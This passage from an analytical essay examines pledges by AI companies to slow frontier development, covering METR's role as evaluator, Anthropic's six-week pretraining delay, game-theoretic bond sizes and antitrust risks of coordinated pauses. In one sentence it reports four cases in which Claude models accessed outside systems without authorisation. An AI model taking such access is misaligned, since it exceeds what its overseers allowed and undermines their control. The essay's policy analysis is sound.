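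The explanation is reasonable, but it exposes a difficulty for any pledge aimed at competitors. Competitors most need to see the evidence, because they have to decide whether to slow down too, and they are also the readers Anthropic most wants to keep it from. They have to rely on METR's judgement instead. METR wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, which limits how useful its judgement is to them.

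The other report gives them some reason to trust METR. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An evaluator that only repeated its host's view would be useless to a competitor, but METR published a finding that Anthropic might have preferred to avoid.

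SE Gyges had rejected the whole arrangement a month before it began, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic, and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. Gyges quoted METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to withdraw.

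Under Anthropic's standard for independence, evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. That answers only part of this objection, because a friendship can also make someone reluctant to publish bad news. The other two complaints also have some force, since six people can follow only part of what a frontier company does and have no power to stop a training run.

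Gyges is less convincing about Anthropic's freedom to end the arrangement. Anthropic could end it, but everyone would notice, and rivals would draw their own conclusions. Rivals need METR's evaluators to notice a broken promise and be able to report it, which doesn't require the authority of a bank regulator. It is too early to tell whether the evaluators would do this, because Anthropic has made hardly any promises about pace that it could break.

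### Anthropic's training delay

On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced a slowdown that Anthropic had already begun. The company had delayed pretraining its next model, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company had also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment.

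Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that the company introduced a 14-day wait before using a new model to help improve future ones. Gangwar adds that Anthropic wants other companies to delay too, but didn't make its own delay conditional on theirs.

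Amodei considers six weeks a large sacrifice. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he points out that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a company leads its American rivals by three months, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of that lead. The same delay uses up about 23 per cent of a six-month lead over Chinese models, or about 12 per cent of a twelve-month lead.

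Delaying Anthropic's next training run probably delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by much less time, because its competitors can continue training.

A rival judging Anthropic's sincerity should give more weight to how much the delay set the company back than to how much safer it made the world. A company intent on racing would avoid giving up half its lead, whether or not doing so made anyone else safer. But Anthropic may have lost much less than six weeks of its lead if its researchers used the six-week delay to improve the next model. Better security also protects the company's most valuable property from theft, so some of the work would have benefited Anthropic anyway.

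Rivals can't easily check the delay either. Outsiders can't observe a training run that hasn't started, and a company short of computing power or waiting for better data could describe an ordinary postponement as restraint. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this. Embedded evaluators could help if they saw the original schedule and confirmed that the company had been ready to start in November.

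The 14-day wait is even harder to verify from outside because it concerns internal use. It also slows a company fairly little, since researchers can keep using the previous model during those two weeks and lose only the new model's advantage over it. That advantage will matter more if each new model speeds up research a lot, which is the situation Amodei fears.

The release pause and the staff moves are probably the hardest steps for a racer to copy, because they give up sales and skilled labour. Even so, Anthropic expects to gain something from being careful. Amodei writes that when recruits choose Anthropic for a particular safety practice and say so to the companies they turned down, those companies soon become more interested in it. Customers and the press can have a similar effect. If he is right, rivals have a reason to adopt some safety practices whether or not they trust Anthropic.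 But the more a practice helps with recruitment, the less rivals can learn from it about Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices.

None of Anthropic's earlier promises clearly required the delay. In June, the company had said it expected to slow down or pause if others verifiably did so, and that condition had not been met. Rivals can therefore learn little from the delay about whether Anthropic keeps inconvenient promises, but they can see that it will sometimes slow down without waiting for them.

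Amodei wrote in the November essay that he still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. That makes the word "pause" in the June statement harder to rely on. A rival that halted all its training in the hope that Anthropic would do the same might find that Anthropic only slowed down.

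He put more weight on legislation. His proposed law would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to keep AI from taking over its own development entirely, and provide for pacing frontier development. The proposal fits his argument that the later steps need coordination. If the law has some chance of passing, a company that supports being bound by it also takes more risk than one that only issues a pledge.

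### Whether the pledges caused any restraint

By December several companies had endorsed a slower pace, all six signatories had promised audits, and two had slowed some of their own training since August. The pledges may not have caused this behaviour, because the companies were also reacting to the same events and might have acted in much the same way if nobody had pledged anything.

Suppose two developers ignore each other completely. After a serious incident, each slows down with probability 0.8, and otherwise with probability 0.1. If an incident is as likely as not, each developer has a 45 per cent chance of slowing down. The chance that both do is

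0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.325

An observer who doesn't know whether there has been an incident, but sees the first developer slow down, should therefore raise the probability that the second will too from 45 per cent to about 72 per cent (0.325 / 0.45), even though the first developer has had no influence on the second. Once the observer learns that an incident has happened, the probability that the second developer slows down is 80 per cent whatever the first one does.

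The real companies had several incidents to react to. Besides the Hugging Face breach, Mascellino lists four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models accessed outside systems without authorisation, and a testing incident that Meta disclosed. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the training delay, but he had named the Hugging Face breach as one of his two reasons for slowing down, so the events of July probably had some influence on the decision.

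The companies also faced the same voters and legislators. OpenAI and Google could both have expected new rules if they carried on as before. When all the companies made reassuring statements within nine hours, each may have been speaking mainly to Congress. Similarly, if OpenAI hires an auditor by December 31, it will be meeting a date agreed with the White House, so the hiring alone won't show whether Altman's promise to match Anthropic had any effect.

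OpenAI slowed Astra before Amodei's essay appeared, and Altman said that pacing had been a main topic inside the company for weeks, so the essay can't have started OpenAI's interest in slowing down. It probably did influence what Altman promised, because he adopted Amodei's specific proposal for evaluators within hours of reading it. This is some evidence that one company's pledge can shape another's, at least when the step it asks for is fairly easy to take.

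There is less evidence that pledges changed anyone's pace. Anthropic delayed its model eleven weeks after its rivals had endorsed the idea, and their support may have made the decision easier. But Amodei presented the delay as Anthropic's own initiative and didn't say he trusted the others to follow, so Anthropic might have waited until January even without their endorsements.

Clearer evidence of coordination would be a company slowing down soon after a rival does, without an incident or government deadline of its own, and speeding up again if the rival breaks its word. The other developers could now respond to Anthropic's delay in this way. In January, Anthropic will have to decide whether its model is ready to train and how much weight to give to what its competitors did during the delay.

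## How costly a broken pledge must be

Anthropic chose its six-week delay freely and could choose differently next time. A developer that wants rivals to rely on its future conduct can put up a bond, meaning anything of value that it loses if it breaks its pledge. The size of bond needed can differ greatly depending on whether it only has to stop the developer from lying or also has to make holding back worth the risk.

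### Honest pledges and safe restraint

Suppose both developers in Aumann's game pledge restraint, and one that races while the other holds back pays a penalty *F*. (This *F* is not the prize in the RAND model.) The penalty changes only *b*, the payoff from racing while the rival holds back, which falls from 8 to 8 − *F*. A developer that plans to race gets 7 if its rival races too, and 8 − *F* if its rival believes a false pledge and holds back. Lying gains it at most 1 − *F*, so any penalty above 1 makes lying unprofitable.

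A penalty of 1 does much less to make restraint safe. It lowers the critical belief, 7 / (8 + *F*), from 7/8 to 7/9. A developer that holds back alone still gets nothing, because its rival pays the fine to somebody else. The penalty may help more by making the developer more confident in its rival, since a rival that planned to race would have had no reason to pledge. But the rival may still race if it fears that nobody believes its pledge.

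The penalty could instead apply to any developer that races after pledging restraint, whatever its rival does. Both *b* and *d* then fall by *F*, and the critical belief becomes (7 − *F*) / 8. Or the racer could pay *F* to the developer that held back, which lowers *b* and raises *c* by *F* and gives the same critical belief.

| *F* | Fine only if the rival held back | Fine whatever the rival does | Payment to a rival that held back |
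|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7/8 | 7/8 | 7/8 |
| 1 | 7/9 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 7/11 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 7 | 7/15 | 0 | 0 |

A fine that depends on the rival's restraint cannot bring the critical belief to zero, however large it is. The general fine and compensation both do so when *F* is 7. These two designs give the same critical beliefs, but compensation leaves a developer better off if its rival races. With *F* at 3, a developer that holds back alone gets 3 under compensation and 0 under the general fine. If both race, each gets 7 under compensation and 4 under the general fine.

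### Larger temptations

A prisoner's dilemma requires a bigger penalty. In the earlier example, *a* is 90, *b* is 120, *c* is 10 and *d* is 70. A penalty that applies whatever the rival does creates a stag hunt once it exceeds 30, because racing alone then yields less than mutual restraint. A penalty of 40 lowers *b* to 80 and *d* to 30, so the critical belief is 20 / (10 + 20), or 2/3.

A developer determined to race would still lie at that level. If it admits its plans and its rival races too, it gets 70. If its rival believes a false pledge, it gets 80 even after paying the fine. Lying becomes the worse choice only when the fine exceeds 50, the gap between the original *b* and *d*. Above 60, racing when the rival also races yields less than the 10 from holding back alone, so restraint is best whatever the rival does, and the developer doesn't have to trust it.

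These figures assume certain and immediate punishment. Suppose a developer thinks a breach has a one-in-four chance of being detected, and values a fine due in two years at 64 per cent of the same fine today. Each point of a fine due in two years then counts for only 0.16 points in its decision. In Aumann's game, the fine needed to stop lying rises from 1 to 6.25. In the dilemma, it rises from 50 to 312.5, more than twice what the developer gets by racing alone.

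For real companies, the bond could be enormous. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion before its June essay. If deceiving its rivals would add 5 per cent to the value of a company worth that much, the bond would have to exceed about $48 billion, or about $300 billion with the same chance of detection and the same delay. Even that might not deter a company that expected AGI to make it vastly richer.

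### Burning money and tying hands

A developer can also give something up when it makes a pledge, which game theorists call burning money. In *Multi-Sided Pre-Play Communication by Burning Money*, Sjaak Hurkens (1996) studied games in which more than one player can do this.

Burnt money is gone whatever the developer does next, so it doesn't affect the choice between restraint and racing. Burning it can still show what the developer expects, for the same reason that a paid message can. Suppose both players in Aumann's game expect to race and get 7 each, and one of them publicly destroys 1.5. That player can now get at most 6.5 by racing, which is less than the original 7, but 7.5 if both hold back.

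The sacrifice must be more than *b* − *d*, so that a racer won't make it, and less than *a* − *d*, so that an honest developer will. In Aumann's game it must be between 1 and 2. In the second Manchester game it must be between 200 and 300 points, well above the 50-point charge discussed earlier. In the dilemma no sacrifice works, because it would have to be both more than 50 and less than 20. A bond can work there because an honest developer gets it back.

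James Fearon (1997) drew a similar distinction for states in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*. Leaders can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, or tie their hands by making a public commitment that voters would punish them for abandoning. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, but this raises the risk of war.

Anthropic's delay was a sunk cost, so it doesn't make racing next year any more expensive. A pledge backed by a bond would, because the company would lose the bond if it broke the pledge. But a developer that has to hold back whatever its rival does may end up holding back alone.

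### What developers could lose

| Possible bond | Who could detect a breach | What the developer would lose | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Staff, evaluators, journalists | Recruits, employees and customers | Weeks to years |
| Liability for misleading statements | Regulators, investors, customers | Fines or damages | Usually years |
| Contract with a deposit | An auditor the parties have chosen | The deposit | Days or weeks after a ruling |
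| Statutory duty | A regulator, with help from evaluators | Fines, or permission to release a model | At once for a ban, longer for fines |

Using reputation to punish broken pledges requires no new institution, but it probably resembles the weakest design in the earlier table. Staff and customers would readily forgive a company for speeding up after a rival broke its pledge, so the penalty would apply mainly when the rival had held back, and it would not compensate that rival. Customers might also prefer the better model that racing produced.

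Employees could make it more damaging for their company to break its pledge by promising in advance to stop work on more capable models if it did. A company can't easily replace its best researchers, and they would see the breach themselves. But they would risk their jobs, and in the United States a researcher on an H-1B visa who lost their job would generally have 60 days to find a new sponsor.

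The law on misleading statements already applies to some pledges. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, and the commission has used it against companies that broke published privacy promises. Investors who sued over a failed forecast would generally have to show that the company didn't believe the forecast when it was made. That standard covers the racer in Aumann's argument, who lies when pledging, but not a sincere developer that later changes its mind. Without internal documents, it would also be hard to prove that Anthropic didn't believe its statement "we expect that we would slow down."

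California has come closer to attaching a bond to written policies. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, which is about a millionth of Anthropic's valuation. A company can also revise its framework if it publishes the new version and explains any important change.

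A contract could set a much larger penalty. Each developer might place money with an independent escrow agent, who would return it at the end of the agreed period or, if an auditor found a breach, pay it to the developers that had kept their pledges. This would implement the compensation design and avoid years in court. The parties would have to define a breach precisely, because each would profit from proving that a competitor had committed one.

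Locking up $48 billion would be expensive even for a company that intended to keep its pledge. Developers could deposit their own shares instead. A 5 per cent stake becomes more valuable if racing succeeds, so the penalty would also tend to grow with the temptation to break the pledge. But a court might refuse to enforce the contract if it found that the agreement on mutual restraint broke competition law.

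A statute could penalize a developer regardless of what its rivals did, and could cover companies that had never made a pledge. It would also allow embedded evaluators' findings to lead to penalties. Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective only because they are backed by serious government penalties. That is a good reason to add penalties, but evaluators would still be needed because a regulator can't punish a breach it never hears about. Fines may take years of appeals to collect, so a regulator that could block a release would deter developers more. Neither fines nor the power to block releases would reach a foreign developer that didn't sell its models in the country.

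### Pledges that wait for enough signatures

Bonds bring back the problem of who goes first. Suppose a developer in Aumann's game expects that if it doesn't sign, both sides will race and get 7 each. If it signs alone, with a bond large enough to make it keep its word, it gets 9 if its rival holds back and 0 if its rival races. It should sign only if it thinks the probability that its rival will hold back is at least 7/9.

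A threshold pledge avoids this risk by taking effect only when enough developers have signed. If there are two developers and each would be fined more than 7 for breaking the pledge, whatever the other does, each gets 9 when both sign. If only one signs, the pledge doesn't take effect and both can still race for 7, so neither can lose by signing. The same arrangement works in the dilemma with a fine above 60, and gives each developer 90 instead of 70.

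Without a bond, a threshold pledge protects a developer from having to move first but not from being deceived. A developer that intended to keep racing would willingly sign, wait for the others to reach the threshold, and continue racing while they held back.

Choosing a threshold gets harder with more developers. If each of five would sign with probability 0.8, independently of the others, the chance that all five sign is about 33 per cent, and the chance that at least four do is about 74 per cent. But a threshold of four lets one company race while the rest hold back, and each may try to be that company. A threshold of five gives every developer a veto. *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely* (Hoffman, 2026) argues that cutthroat competition is ingrained in technology executives and that Zuckerberg wants no part of such a pact. If so, a pledge that needed Meta's signature might never take effect.

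### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a more detailed scheme in 2023, which would begin a pause when a test found a dangerous capability. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes its five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and withholds related research.
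3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar models and research.
4. Developers analyse the capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes once the safeguards meet agreed thresholds.

Under the third step, a developer loses less by admitting a problem, because its competitors stop too. But a developer that is behind might welcome a test result that stopped the leader, and every developer would have a reason to argue that its own models weren't similar enough to count.

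Alaga and Schuett offered four versions of the pause, which differ in what holds developers to it. Felstead assessed the legal risk of each under American antitrust law, which protects competition between companies.

| Version | What holds developers to the pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Little, if each company really decides alone |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among the developers | Considerable |
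| Mutual auditor | Each developer's separate contract with the same auditor | Easier to defend, but still a risk |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation | None from complying with it |

The auditor version has the same problem, because one company's failed test would still restrict another company's output. Felstead thinks an independent auditor using objective tests would at least give the companies a plausible defence.

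### Whether rivals may lawfully agree to pause

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. But they usually treat an agreement to restrict output as illegal per se, without considering its justification. A joint pause in developing and releasing models closely resembles an agreement to restrict output.

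The companies couldn't count on a safety defence even under the rule of reason. Felstead points to *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. In that case, an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A court might be more sympathetic to a pause if the risks were catastrophic and fell on people who aren't customers of any AI company, but a company's lawyers would still have to warn of years of litigation. Plaintiffs can claim triple damages, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials choose not to.

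Firm commitments, verification and penalties for defection make a pledge believable, but Felstead notes that they also prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. A company can avoid most of the risk by pledging alone and leaving its rivals free to do as they like, but rivals then have less reason to rely on the pledge.

In an older example, OpenAI's charter promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that stopping competition could pass as a unilateral decision, but that assisting the rival would presumably need its consent and so might become an unlawful agreement.

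Four consumers have already sued over the September pledges. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, filed in California on September 18, they accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, and they seek triple damages and an injunction. The plaintiffs claim the slowdown reduced the value of subscriptions, but they don't object to companies asking the government for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

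Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs' evidence consists almost entirely of public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance, and their complaint describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". A central question is whether these statements amount to an agreement, since courts have held that companies don't break Section 1 of the Sherman Act merely by following one another's conduct.

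This kind of liability discourages restraint, because damages depend on how much customers lose. A company that keeps its pledge may owe a great deal, while one that breaks it by racing does its customers little harm. Suppose the expected cost of litigation after mutual restraint is *L*, so that *a* in Aumann's game falls to 9 − *L*. The critical belief becomes 7 / (8 − *L*). If *L* is 0.5, it rises from 7/8 to 14/15. If *L* is between 1 and 2, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual restraint is no longer an equilibrium.

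In his September essay, Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering certain safety conversations between competitors. Constantin reports that Amodei wanted governments to permit the discussions but didn't think governments had to take part. Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI didn't intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs in *Buist* cite Amodei's request as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead as evidence of intent.

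A waiver for conversations could still be useful because it would let executives explain their reasons and discuss what evidence of a pause they would accept, which a short public pledge can't do. But it wouldn't necessarily let them agree to a pause or to penalties for breaking one.

Some opponents doubt the companies' motives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that want both safety regulation and antitrust exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration dismissed the companies' approaches to Congress and regulators as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). A joint slowdown could protect the leading companies from competition. But a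 company could also sincerely want both regulation and an exemption, since the exemption would let it coordinate with rivals while Congress was still debating the rules.

Other critics think existing law is flexible enough. Most of the antitrust specialists on a panel in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another objected to letting agencies weigh safety benefits against harm to competition at all, because people might then claim the same treatment for other social goals. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. That seems right for shared tests and incident reports,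 but a binding pause is still the hardest case.

Felstead favours narrow legal changes over a general exemption. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge some joint research under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Congress could amend it to allow temporary, reviewable restrictions that address specific dangers. This would protect a bonded pause much better than permission to talk would. Congress could also copy a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, describes a similar bill from Senators Banks and Schiff that would exempt AI companies that share threat information.

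Regulators could act sooner. The Department of Justice and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and have since opened an inquiry into what should replace them. Developers could also ask the department for a business review letter stating its view of a specific pausing plan before they signed anything. Private plaintiffs could still sue after a favourable letter, but a law requiring the pause would largely remove the antitrust problem.

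American permission also wouldn't settle whether an agreement between developers is legal in Europe. Constantin reports that the EU abolished individual exemptions from its competition rules in 2004, and that it has since written only one soft safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors, which covers sustainability.
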